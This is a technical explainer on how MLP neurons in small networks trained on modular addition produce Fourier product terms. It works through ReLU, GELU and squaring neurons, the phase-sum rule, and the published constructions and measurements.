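# How MLP neurons multiply Fourier terms in networks that learn modular addition

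## Adding with waves, and the step that needs multiplication

Modular addition adds two numbers a and b, divides the sum by a fixed number P, the modulus, and keeps the remainder. Clock faces work modulo 12, so five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Small neural networks can learn modular addition from examples, and researchers who have taken such networks apart found that many of them turn the two numbers into sine and cosine waves and combine the waves. On the usual account, combining them requires products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but the neurons in these networks only add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero.

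*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the task a canonical problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a trained network's weights which algorithm the network runs. The networks are small enough for a researcher to inspect every weight and run every possible input. The findings may also matter outside this toy setting, since *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) proposes that three mid-sized language models add ordinary numbers with a version of the same algorithm.

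### The task and the network

The standard account comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. The network reads a, b and an equals sign, in that order. At the equals sign, it produces a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers c, and it predicts the answer with the highest score.

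Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 at the number's place and 0 everywhere else. An embedding table converts this into a vector of 128 entries. Four attention heads then carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons transforms the information there, and two output matrices turn the result into scores.

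There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. They made 40,000 passes over the training data, with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights. The network soon fitted its training pairs perfectly but still failed on the others, and its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes. The researchers had set out to explain this delayed generalisation, known as grokking. Because the finished network gives correct answers for pairs absent from its training data, it must use a method rather than a memorised table.

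### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call the method Fourier multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues renamed it the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. The method has three stages.

1. **Waves.** Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/P. The network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each pair of values marks a point on a circle. Numbers that differ by P land on the same point, so the wrap-around comes for free.

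2. **Products.** The network multiplies waves in a by waves in b and combines the four products into two angle-sum terms:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. **Read-off.** For every candidate answer c the network computes

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a+b modulo P.

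One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. With P = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two waves therefore puts it far below the correct answer, and further frequencies do the same for other wrong answers. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, called its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

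### A sum worked by hand

Take P = 12 and k = 1, so that w is 30 degrees, and add a = 8 and b = 5. The number 8 sits at 240 degrees and 5 at 150 degrees. The waves are cos(wa) = −0.5 and sin(wa) = −0.866 for the first number, cos(wb) = −0.866 and sin(wb) = 0.5 for the second. Multiplying them gives the four product terms:

| Product term | Value |
|---|---|
| cos(wa)cos(wb) | 0.433 |
| sin(wa)sin(wb) | −0.433 |
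| sin(wa)cos(wb) | 0.750 |
| cos(wa)sin(wb) | −0.250 |

The cosine of the angle sum is 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866, and the sine is 0.750 − 0.250 = 0.5. Those are the coordinates of 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The score of each answer c is then 0.866 cos(30°c) + 0.5 sin(30°c). It equals 1 at c = 1, 0.866 at the neighbours 0 and 2, and 0.5 at 11 and 3. Its lowest value is −1, at c = 7, which is opposite 1 on the dial.

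### Why the products are the hard part

The network can produce the waves with a linear operation. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix picks out one column of the matrix, and that column can hold any numbers. The network can therefore compute any function of a alone, including cos(wa), by storing its values in a table.

The read-off is linear too, although its formula contains products. For a given answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store. In the example, the score for c = 3 is 0 × 0.866 + 1 × 0.5, where the 0 and the 1 are the same for every a and b. Because both stages are linear, a researcher can look for them directly in the weight matrices using the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of P numbers as a sum of waves and gives the amount of each.

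Both factors of cos(wa)cos(wb) vary with the input, so no weighted sum of waves in a and waves in b can produce it. Such a sum has the form f(a) + g(b), so moving a from 0 to 6 changes it by the same amount whatever b is. On the clock face, that move takes the product from 1 to −1 when b = 0, but from −1 to 1 when b = 6. *The Clock and the Pizza* lists multiplication as the non-linear operation that the Clock requires. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise distinguishes computing the angle sum, which needs second-order interactions, from adding the two embedding vectors, which is linear.

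Could the network skip the products and simply add the two points on the circle? Two textbook formulas, which LibreTexts' *Sum-Product Identities* derives from the angle-addition rules, give the result of trying:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2)

The sum contains a+b, but at half the angle and multiplied by a factor that depends on a−b and can be negative. On the clock face, 0 + 1 and 8 + 5 both give 1, but the arrows for 0 and 1 add up to an arrow pointing at 15 degrees, while those for 8 and 5 add up to one pointing at 195 degrees, the opposite direction. A linear read-off that gives the answer 1 a positive score for one pair must therefore give it a negative score for the other. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, describe the same obstacle in a completely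 linear model. The model almost works, but it needs two outputs for every answer, on opposite sides of the circle, and these cancel when added together. They solve this by putting a non-linear function between the two linear parts.

The reverse identities, from products to sums, matter just as much for what follows:

cos(wa)cos(wb) = ½[cos(w(a+b)) + cos(w(a−b))]

sin(wa)sin(wb) = ½[cos(w(a−b)) − cos(w(a+b))]

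sin(wa)cos(wb) = ½[sin(w(a+b)) + sin(w(a−b))]

Each product term combines a wave in a+b and a wave in a−b, each at half amplitude. Subtracting sin(wa)sin(wb) from cos(wa)cos(wb) cancels the wave in a−b and leaves cos(w(a+b)). The read-off uses only the waves in a+b, so a network that obtained them another way would not need to form the four products separately.

### Neurons, phases and the tests

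A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called its pre-activation. It then applies a fixed function to that number to get its activation. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Some related networks use GELU, a similar but smooth function that multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The weights are fixed after training, so the weighted sum never multiplies one input by another. Attention can multiply one input-dependent quantity by another, and it supplies some of the products in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

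Any weighted sum of cos(wa) and sin(wa) is itself a single wave, R cos(wa + φ). The two weights determine its height R and its shift φ, called the phase. If attention only passes the waves along, the pre-activation of a neuron that works at one frequency is

R₁ cos(wa + φ₁) + R₂ cos(wb + φ₂) + constant

with an input phase for each number. This is exactly the form f(a) + g(b) that cannot equal a product. Whatever multiplying the neuron contributes has to come from the bend in ReLU.

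Two matrices lie between the activations and the scores. As both are linear, Nanda and colleagues multiplied them into one, the neuron-logit map W_L, which has a row for each of the 113 answers and a column for each of the 512 neurons. A side path also carries information around the neurons straight to the output, but accuracy stayed the same when they set it to zero. To a good approximation, then, the score of an answer is a plain sum over neurons:

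score of c ≈ Σᵢ W_L[c, i] × activation of neuron i

If the column for a neuron follows a wave cos(wc + ψ) as c runs through the answers, ψ is that neuron's output phase.

Researchers measure how well a formula describes a neuron by the fraction of variance it explains. They sum the squared difference between the formula and the actual activation over all pairs of inputs, divide by the total squared deviation of the activation from its mean, and subtract the result from 1. A perfect formula scores 100%, and one that does no better than the mean scores 0%. The best approximation to the product cos(wa)cos(wb) of the form f(a) + g(b) explains 0% of its variance, so adding a wave in a to a wave in b cannot even partly reproduce the product.

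A formula can closely fit a neuron's activations even if they have no influence on the network's answers. Ablation tests for that influence by removing a component and measuring the drop in performance. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), setting 28 neurons in one layer of a Llama language model to zero, or 0.2% of the layer's neurons, cut its accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%. Results like these show where a computation happens, but not how it works. A more specific test replaces each activation with the value that a proposed formula gives. If the network performs as well as before, the formula captures what the rest of the network uses. However, the formula describes only the neuron's output, so it can pass this test without explaining how ReLU turned a sum of waves into that output.

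That gap leaves three things to explain. The first is how a neuron of this kind, alone or in a group, could mathematically produce a product or an angle-sum term. The second is what evidence shows that neurons in trained networks do so. The third is the state of the research, which has explained this step less precisely than the steps before and after it. Nanda and colleagues give the trigonometric identities for the middle stage of their algorithm and add only that the attention and MLP layers compute them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that this work had described what enters and leaves the MLP, but not how the MLP gets from one to the other. In 2026, He and colleagues still wrote that earlier studies had identified the waves and phases of individual neurons without fully explaining how these combine into a solution.

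## How one neuron makes a product out of a sum

Suppose a neuron has a single frequency w, both input waves have amplitude 1, and there is no bias. Let u = wa + φ₁ and v = wb + φ₂ be the angles of the two inputs, including the neuron's input phases. The activation function receives only the pre-activation, cos u + cos v. The algorithm needs the product cos u cos v, which is a weighted sum of the four product terms, with weights fixed by the phases.

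### A neuron that squares

The calculation is simplest for a neuron that squares its pre-activation instead of applying ReLU:

(cos u + cos v)² = cos²u + cos²v + 2 cos u cos v

The product appears exactly, with a coefficient of 2. Because cos²u = ½ + ½ cos 2u, the other two terms amount to a constant and two waves at double the frequency:

(cos u + cos v)² = 1 + ½(cos 2u + cos 2v) + 2 cos u cos v

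Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used this expansion to solve modular addition by hand, writing down cosine weights for a network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons and deriving its output. In his version, the product appears as two waves, cos(u+v) + cos(u−v). cos(u+v) is an angle-sum term, shifted by the two input phases. The network doesn't need cos(u−v), which depends on a−b, or the double-frequency waves, so other neurons have to cancel them.

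Squaring also cures the half angle and the changes of sign that spoiled the plain sum of the two points on the circle. In terms of u and v, the sum formula is

cos u + cos v = 2 cos((u−v)/2) cos((u+v)/2)

and squaring both sides gives

(cos u + cos v)² = [1 + cos(u−v)] [1 + cos(u+v)]

The half angles are now whole angles, and the factor that depends on a−b can no longer be negative. Pearce and colleagues use the same steps to prove that a suitable set of squaring neurons solves modular addition exactly. When they replaced the square with ReLU, the result was close but not exact.

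### Splitting ReLU in two

Gromov found that his handwritten weights also work with ReLU, although the network needs more neurons to reach 100% accuracy. He had accuracy measurements but no proof. A short calculation shows where ReLU gets its product from. It starts by splitting the function into two halves:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

For x = 3, x/2 and |x|/2 are both 1.5, and they add up to 3. For x = −3, they are −1.5 and 1.5, and they add up to 0. The x/2 term is linear, so applying it to cos u + cos v halves the height of both waves without creating a product. Any product must therefore come from |x|/2. Like x², |x| is symmetric around zero and rises on both sides.

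Taking absolute values in the sum formula gives

|cos u + cos v| = 2 |cos((u+v)/2)| |cos((u−v)/2)|

The absolute value of a cosine has a standard Fourier series:

|cos x| = 2/π + (4/(3π)) cos 2x − (4/(15π)) cos 4x + …

It contains only even multiples of x, because |cos x| repeats every half turn. Inserting x = (u+v)/2 turns cos 2x into cos(u+v), so the half angles disappear here too. The next step is to multiply the series for (u+v)/2 by the series for (u−v)/2, double the result and collect terms:

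- The two constants give 8/π².
- A constant from one series times the first wave of the other gives (16/(3π²)) [cos(u+v) + cos(u−v)], which equals (32/(3π²)) cos u cos v.
- The two first waves give (16/(9π²)) (cos 2u + cos 2v).

Halving these and adding the linear half gives the expansion for ReLU:

ReLU(cos u + cos v) ≈ 0.405 + 0.5(cos u + cos v) + 0.540 cos u cos v + 0.090(cos 2u + cos 2v)

The coefficient of the product is 16/(3π²), or 0.540. The largest term left out is −0.108 cos 2u cos 2v, and the others are smaller still. Four pairs of angles show how good the approximation is:

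| u | v | cos u + cos v | ReLU, exact | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0° | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.470 |
| 120° | 180° | −1.5 | 0 | −0.030 |
| 0° | 180° | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 90° | 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |

The formula is least accurate at u = v = 90°. The pre-activation there is exactly at the bend of ReLU, and a few smooth waves cannot reproduce a sharp corner.

The neuron's output still differs a lot from the product. On the clock face with zero phases, 8 + 5 has the angles 240° and 150°, and 2 + 11 has the angles 60° and 330°. Both sums come to 1 o'clock, and both pairs have cos u cos v = 0.433. Yet the neuron outputs 0 for 8 + 5 and 1.366 for 2 + 11, because the linear half has opposite signs in the two cases. Conversely, the neuron outputs 0 for both 0 + 6 and 3 + 3, but their products are −1 and 0. So saying that a neuron multiplies can only mean that its output contains a product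 among other terms.

### How much of the output is product

The expansion also gives each term's share of the neuron's variance. The shares below are calculated for the idealised neuron, not taken from published measurements. They assume that u and v are spread evenly and independently around the circle, which is nearly true when a and b run through all their values.

A wave of height A in one variable has a variance of A²/2, and the product of two waves of height 1, multiplied by A, has a variance of A²/4. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the activation's total variance, which can also be calculated directly from the ReLU. The square of cos u + cos v averages 1, and by symmetry half of that comes from positive pre-activations, so the squared activation averages ½. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.405², leaves a variance of 0.336.

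| Part of the output | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear terms, 0.5(cos u + cos v) | 0.250 | 74% |
| Product, 0.540 cos u cos v | 0.073 | 22% |
| Everything else | 0.013 | 4% |

In the squaring neuron, the product accounts for 80% of the variance and the double-frequency waves account for the other 20%. The product's share is lower in a ReLU neuron only because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 includes the linear term x/2. In |x|/2 alone, the product accounts for 85% of the variance, slightly more than in the squaring neuron.

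When a formula made of a constant, linear waves and product terms fits a neuron's activation well, the fit alone is not strong evidence that the neuron multiplies. For the idealised neuron, this formula explains 96% of the variance, but it still explains 74% without the product terms. Most of the fit therefore comes from the linear terms, which were present before the ReLU was applied. A more telling figure is the share of the remaining 26% that the product terms explain, which is 85% here. The same caution applies to the fits that researchers have made to trained neurons.

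The algorithm uses only half of the 22%. The term 0.540 cos u cos v is the sum of 0.270 cos(u+v) and 0.270 cos(u−v), and the algorithm uses only the first, which is the wave in a+b and supplies 11% of the neuron's variance. The network can still work with such a neuron because the output weights can combine many neurons so that their unwanted terms cancel.

### Constants and unequal waves

Real neurons can add a constant to the pre-activation, and their two input waves can have different amplitudes. In both cases, a squaring neuron's output still contains the product cos u cos v. A constant t adds the linear terms 2t(cos u + cos v) but leaves the coefficient of the product at 2. Amplitudes R₁ and R₂ change that coefficient to 2R₁R₂.

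With ReLU, a constant moves the bend to a different point of the wave, which changes every coefficient:

| Constant | Coefficient of each linear wave | Coefficient of the product | Linear share | Product share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.305 | 0.426 | 59% | 29% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 74% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.695 | 0.426 | 88% | 8% |
| 2 or more | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Positive and negative constants of the same size weaken the product equally, but a negative constant weakens the linear terms even more, which increases the product's share of the variance. The neuron is then inactive for most inputs and responds only when both waves are near their peaks.

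In the last row the neuron is always on. The two waves can lower the pre-activation by at most 2, so a constant of 2 or more keeps it from becoming negative. ReLU then returns its input unchanged, and the output contains no product of the waves. If the constant is −2 or below, the neuron is always off. A neuron therefore has to be on for some inputs and off for others to produce a product.

Nanda made a version of this calculation in 2022, when he first wrote up the analysis that became the 2023 paper. He regarded attention as the obvious place for a transformer to multiply, and found the use of ReLU for this purpose "very surprising". He then gave an approximation for a neuron with a constant of 0.5:

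ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa)cos(wb)

Nanda's coefficients agree with the row for 0.5 in the table. The formula shows that a ReLU neuron can contain a product, but that the product is small compared with the linear terms. With this constant, it supplies only about a twelfth of the variance. Nanda also reported a group of always-on neurons in his network and was unsure what they were for.

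Unequal heights also weaken the product. If the wave in b is half as tall as the wave in a, the coefficient of the product falls from 0.540 to 0.308, and its share of the variance falls from 22% to 12%. When the wave in b is very small, the wave in a alone determines whether the neuron is on. The neuron then passes the small wave when cos u is positive and blocks it when cos u is negative, which multiplies the wave in b by a square wave of ones and zeros. For a small height r, the resulting product has a coefficient of about 0.64r, but most of the output depends on a alone.

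### GELU

Near zero, GELU has the series

GELU(x) = x/2 + x²/√(2π) − x⁴/(6√(2π)) + …

At x = 0.5, these three terms give 0.3456, and the exact value is 0.3457. Like ReLU, GELU is x/2 plus a symmetric part, and only the symmetric part can create products. For small inputs, the symmetric part is very close to 0.399x². For large positive or negative inputs, GELU multiplies x by a probability close to 1 or 0, so it approaches ReLU.

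The height of the input waves therefore affects the shares of variance in a GELU neuron, but not in a ReLU neuron with no constant, where doubling the input just doubles the output. In a GELU neuron with waves of height R, the linear terms grow in proportion to R, but the product at first grows as R². At a height of 1, the shares are 75% linear and 21% product, almost the same as for ReLU. At a height of 0.1, the symmetric part is very nearly a square, but the product supplies only 0.6% of the variance because the linear terms are much larger.

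A constant added to a neuron's input can remove the linear terms. GELU reaches its minimum near x = −0.75, where its slope is zero. If the constant is set to that value and the input waves are small, the neuron has almost no linear response, so it roughly squares the sum of the waves. This doesn't work with ReLU. Its slope is 0 on one side of the bend and 1 on the other, so waves too small to cross the bend produce no product.

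When Gromov tried his handwritten weights with GELU, the network reached 100% accuracy only with a very large number of neurons. He does not explain why, but one possible reason is that the pre-activations were too small. His basic network divides every pre-activation by the square root of the input length, which for modulus 97 would leave waves with an amplitude of only about 0.07. If the GELU test used the same scaling, the product made up well under 1% of each neuron's variance, and the network would have needed many neurons to cancel the rest.

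### Building a square from many ReLUs

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) compares what ReLU neurons and sine neurons can do in principle, when the weights are chosen for the task. Two sine neurons are enough for exact modular addition. Neither has to multiply waves, because the weights can make the pre-activation equal to the angle wa + wb. The first neuron takes the sine of that angle, which is already an angle-sum term, and the second adds a quarter turn to get the cosine.

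ReLU does not square its input, so Huang and Li approximate z² with straight line segments. They divide the range from −1 to 1 into N equal parts and, over each part, draw a straight line between the points on the curve at its two ends. Each change of slope takes one ReLU neuron, and the whole approximation takes at most N + 1 neurons. Between neighbouring endpoints p and q, the line lies above the curve by exactly (z − p)(q − z), which reaches its maximum of 1/N² at the midpoint.

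With N = 2, the line is |z|, which differs from z² by at most ¼, so the symmetric half of a single ReLU neuron is the crudest version of this construction. With N = 7, eight ReLU neurons reproduce the square to within 1/49. Adding more pieces can make the error arbitrarily small.

Squares are enough to recover the angle sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = ½[(cos(wa) + cos(wb))² − (sin(wa) + sin(wb))² − (cos(2wa) + cos(2wb))]

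For 8 + 5 on the clock face, the two squares are 1.866 and 0.134 and the double-frequency waves cancel, so the result is 0.866, the cosine of 1 o'clock. The last bracket removes the double-frequency waves that squaring creates. That bracket is a wave in a plus a wave in b, so a pair of ReLU neurons can pass it on unchanged, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. The sine of the angle sum takes two more squares and another such pair. Each frequency needs four squares of eight neurons each, plus four extra neurons, or 36 in all. Huang and Li use P frequencies, for a total of 36P neurons, and prove that the network gives the right answer for every pair of inputs.

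The proof shows that ReLU neurons can multiply, and how accurately, but it does not describe what training produces. The construction needs 4,068 neurons for P = 113, while the transformer of Nanda and colleagues has 512. It needs 2,412 for P = 67, while Pearce and colleagues trained a network that solves the task with 24. Those 24 neurons cover four frequencies, an average of six per frequency, which is too few to assemble even one of the squares, since each takes eight. Huang and Li also found that trained ReLU networks use fewer neurons than their construction and separate right answers from wrong ones by a wider margin than it guarantees, relative to the size of the weights. They attribute the difference to the construction's inefficiency.

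## How a group of neurons cancels the unwanted terms

A single ReLU neuron multiplies poorly, but a group of neurons with the same frequency and different phases can multiply more accurately. If the output weights match those phases, the waves in a+b add up across the group and the other terms cancel.

### Averaging over the phases

A neuron with input phases φa and φb again has the two angles u = wa + φa and v = wb + φb. If its output phase is the sum of its input phases, a condition we call the phase-sum rule, its output weight for answer c is cos(wc + φa + φb). This weight equals cos(u + v + δ), where δ = w(c − a − b) is the angle between c and the correct answer.

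The neuron adds its activation times this weight to the score of c. Now average that contribution over many neurons whose input phases are independent and spread evenly around the circle. For any fixed a and b, the angles u and v are then also independent and evenly spread, so every wave that still contains u or v averages to zero:

| Term in the activation | Coefficient, square | Coefficient, ReLU | Term times the output weight | Average |
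|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.405 | cos(u+v+δ) | 0 |
| cos u | 0 | 0.500 | ½cos(v+δ) + ½cos(2u+v+δ) | 0 |
| cos 2u | 0.5 | 0.090 | ½cos(u−v−δ) + ½cos(3u+v+δ) | 0 |
| cos(u−v) | 1 | 0.270 | ½cos(2u+δ) + ½cos(2v+δ) | 0 |
| cos(u+v) | 1 | 0.270 | ½cos δ + ½cos(2u+2v+δ) | ½cos δ |

The terms in cos v and cos 2v average to zero in the same way. Only the cos(u+v) term has a nonzero average, which is a multiple of cos δ = cos(w(a+b−c)), the score that the Fourier multiplication algorithm requires. On average, a squaring neuron contributes ½cos(w(a+b−c)), and a ReLU neuron contributes the same wave with a coefficient of exactly 4/(3π²) ≈ 0.135, half of 0.270.

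This average is exact, even though the five-term formula for ReLU is an approximation. The terms that the formula leaves out, such as cos 2u cos 2v, are waves in other multiples of u and v, so they also average to zero. ReLU's sharp corner therefore causes no error in the limit of many neurons. The linear terms, which make up 74% of the neuron's variance, also disappear. Yip and colleagues find that the x/2 half of ReLU vanishes when they replace the sum over neurons with an integral.

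The cancellation depends on the phase-sum rule. If the output phases had no relation to the input phases, cos(u+v) would average to zero along with the unwanted terms. If the output phases all differed from the sum of the input phases by the same angle, the peak of the score would move by that angle.

### Gromov's network of squaring neurons

In Gromov's handwritten network, which relies on this cancellation, neuron k has frequency k and these weights:

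- from input a: cos(2πka/P + φ₁)
- from input b: cos(2πkb/P + φ₂)
- to answer c: cos(2πkc/P + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

In this construction, the phases φ₁ and φ₂ are drawn at random for each neuron. A modulus of 97 has only 48 distinct nonzero frequencies, so in a wide network several neurons share each frequency but have different phases.

Multiplying out the squares gives a sum of waves. Except for cos(2πk(a+b−c)/P), they all contain some combination of the phases φ₁ and φ₂. Because these phases are random across neurons, the waves containing them largely cancel, and their sum is much smaller than the number of neurons N. The phase-free waves all equal 1 when c is correct, so with their coefficient of ½ they add up to N/2. For a wrong c, they sum to zero if the frequency k runs through a complete cycle of P values.

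Because the phases are random, the cancellation is incomplete at any finite width, but it improves as the network gets wider. Gromov calls his solution approximate for this reason.

Gromov then compared trained networks with the handwritten weights. The trained weights were close to periodic, and the quantity φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered strongly around zero. The cluster was tighter with AdamW, a widely used training method with weight decay, than with plain gradient descent. He also took the Fourier transform of the score for answer 6 modulo 97 over all pairs of inputs. In the network trained by gradient descent, it had one series of peaks, for a+b = 6. The handwritten network had the same peaks and some weak extra ones, for 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a−b = 6, which its random phases had not fully cancelled. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the handwritten one. Gromov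 attributes this to training, which adjusts the phases so that they cancel the unwanted terms better than random phases do.

Yip and colleagues argued that Gromov had shown only that the weights of trained networks are roughly single-frequency, and that it would take much more validation to rule out an algorithm different from his formula. Their summary leaves out his measurement of the phases, which is more specific evidence because neurons can have a single frequency without obeying the phase-sum rule. Their objection still holds in part, because Gromov did not test whether the networks stayed accurate when their weights were replaced with ideal waves, or measure how much of the scores his formula explains.

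A later theorem gives a reason to expect such weights, at least for squaring neurons. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) restates this 2023 result by Morwani and colleagues, which concerns networks that maximise the margin, the lead of the correct answer over wrong ones for weights of a given size. If such a network has at least 4(P−1) neurons, or 448 for P = 113, each neuron must have a single frequency and obey the phase-sum rule, and the network must use every frequency. The theorem does not establish whether training reaches such a network.

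### The same weights with ReLU

Two papers from 2026 prove that Gromov's weights also work with ReLU. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, take cosine weights that obey the phase-sum rule, with independent random phases and any non-zero frequencies, for a modulus that is an odd prime. They derive the average contribution of 4/(3π²)cos(w(a+b−c)) per neuron and then bound the random deviations from it. For a given pair of inputs, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

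2P exp(−DΔ²/72), where Δ = (4/(3π²))(1 − cos(2π/P))

and D is the number of neurons. The bound goes to zero as D grows, which proves that the construction works in the limit. It gives no useful guarantee for networks of realistic size. With P = 113, Δ is about 0.0002, and the bound falls below 1 only above roughly nine billion neurons. The main reason is that it has to hold even if all neurons share one frequency, in which case the correct answer barely outscores its neighbours.

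In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) proves the same average and also derives the variance. A ReLU neuron's contribution to the correct answer has a mean of 0.135 and a variance of 0.232, so its standard deviation of 0.48 is more than three times its mean. In a sum over N neurons, the mean grows in proportion to N but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √N, so with enough neurons the mean exceeds the standard deviation.

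For a squaring neuron, the same calculation gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.03. Its ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.49, compared with 0.28 for ReLU. To reach the same ratio for the whole sum, a ReLU network therefore needs about three times as many neurons. Swaroop's tests of constructed networks with modulus 97 fit this estimate well:

| Neurons | Squaring, cosine inputs | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square-wave inputs |
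|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 13.2% | 19.4% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% | 44.5% |
| 96 | 99.7% | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| 192 | 100% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| 384 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With cosine inputs, 96 ReLU neurons do about as well as 32 squaring neurons, and 192 do nearly as well as 64. This roughly threefold difference probably explains most of the extra width that Gromov's weights needed with ReLU.

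The last column is for networks whose input weights are square waves, which take the value 1 where the cosine is positive and −1 where it is negative. The output weights remain cosines. A neuron's pre-activation can then be only 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU returns 2 if both waves are positive and 0 otherwise. With s and t for the two waves, this is

ReLU(s + t) = ½(1 + s)(1 + t) = ½(1 + s + t + st)

for all four combinations of signs. So for square waves, ReLU contains the product st exactly. Swaroop proves that these networks also become perfectly accurate as the width grows. The mean contribution rises to 2/π², or 0.203, and the ratio of mean to standard deviation to 0.30. When the output weights are square waves as well, the ratio drops to 0.26, and accuracy is lower than with cosine outputs at every width tested.

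### What training produces with ReLU

Swaroop included square waves because trained networks had learned something similar. The 15 networks, each with 256 ReLU neurons and different random starting weights, learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs. Most neurons developed strongly periodic weights, and setting the others to zero changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average. In every periodic neuron, the two sets of input weights and the output weights had the same dominant frequency. The phases followed the phase-sum rule with a correlation for angles of 0.9986, where 1 is exact agreement.

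The input weights stayed near a high and a low level, with intermediate values only where the sign changed. A perfect square wave of frequency k also contains waves of frequency 3k and 5k, at 33% and 20% of the main wave's height. In the trained networks, these ratios rose with width but reached only 22% and 7%, so the weights lie between a cosine and a square wave. He and colleagues also found small components at 3k and 5k in their ReLU networks, although cosines fitted those weights almost perfectly.

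To test whether frequencies and phases are enough, Swaroop read them off each trained neuron and rebuilt the network from ideal waves, with every height set to 1 and every constant set to 0. Accuracy on unseen pairs was 99.98% for the original networks, 99.96% after rebuilding with cosines, and 99.92% after rebuilding with square-wave inputs and cosine outputs. This shows that nothing else in the weights is needed for high accuracy. Gromov's paper doesn't include this kind of replacement.

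A rebuilt network's high accuracy doesn't show that the original computes its answers this way, because the rebuilt network can succeed where the original fails. When Swaroop gave 30% of the training examples wrong answers, the trained networks got 0.4% of unseen pairs right, but the rebuilt ones got 95.8%. Networks that had only just memorised clean training data scored 0%, and rebuilding raised this to 85%. Rebuilding networks with random weights gave about 1%, so the procedure does not create the solution by itself. Swaroop concludes that the frequencies and phases form during memorisation and that later training sharpens them. High accuracy after rebuilding is weak evidence of the original network's mechanism unless that network is also accurate and depends on the same neurons. Swaroop's networks meet both conditions when fully trained on clean data.

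Wang and colleagues also measured phases, in networks with 2,000 GELU neurons and modulus 113. During training, neurons with one dominant frequency came to have that same frequency in all three sets of weights and to obey the phase-sum rule. ReLU networks behaved similarly. These measurements support the proof's assumptions about frequencies and the sum of phases, but the proof also requires the two input phases to be independent, which the phase-sum rule does not imply.

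### Phase symmetry and majority voting

In the networks of He and colleagues, both numbers enter through the same table of weights, so each neuron has a single input phase φ instead of two independent ones, and its output phase should be 2φ. They trained 512 ReLU neurons on all pairs modulo 23 and found exactly this relation. Within each frequency, the phases were spread nearly evenly around the circle, which they call phase symmetry. Together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies, which they call frequency diversification. The wave heights were similar across neurons, so no small group dominated the scores.

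He et al. describe the result as majority voting. Each neuron contributes the correct signal plus errors that depend on its phase, and summing over neurons suppresses the errors. They prove this for an idealised network whose neurons square their input, have equal heights, and are evenly divided among all frequencies. The phases need not be random, as long as, within each frequency, arrows drawn at the angles 2φ sum to zero and so do arrows drawn at 4φ.

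Because the two input phases are equal, one type of unwanted term survives. The activation contains the wave cos(2wa + 2φ), and the output weight is cos(wc + 2φ). Their product includes ½cos(w(2a−c)), which does not depend on φ, so averaging over φ cannot remove it. The same happens for b. Summed over all frequencies, these waves produce extra peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, each half as high as the correct peak. For 8 + 5 modulo 23, the correct answer, 13, has the highest output, but 16 and 10 have higher outputs than the remaining answers. Larger weights widen the correct answer's lead. If the input phases were independent, these waves would still contain the difference φa − φb, and averaging would cancel them.

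He et al. tested how much the spread of frequencies and phases matters by building networks of 128 neurons each and measuring their loss, which is low when a network puts high probability on the correct answer. The loss was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11 frequencies and phases spread around the whole circle, and 1.64 with only one frequency. With all the frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, it was 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 a network would get by giving all 23 answers the same probability.

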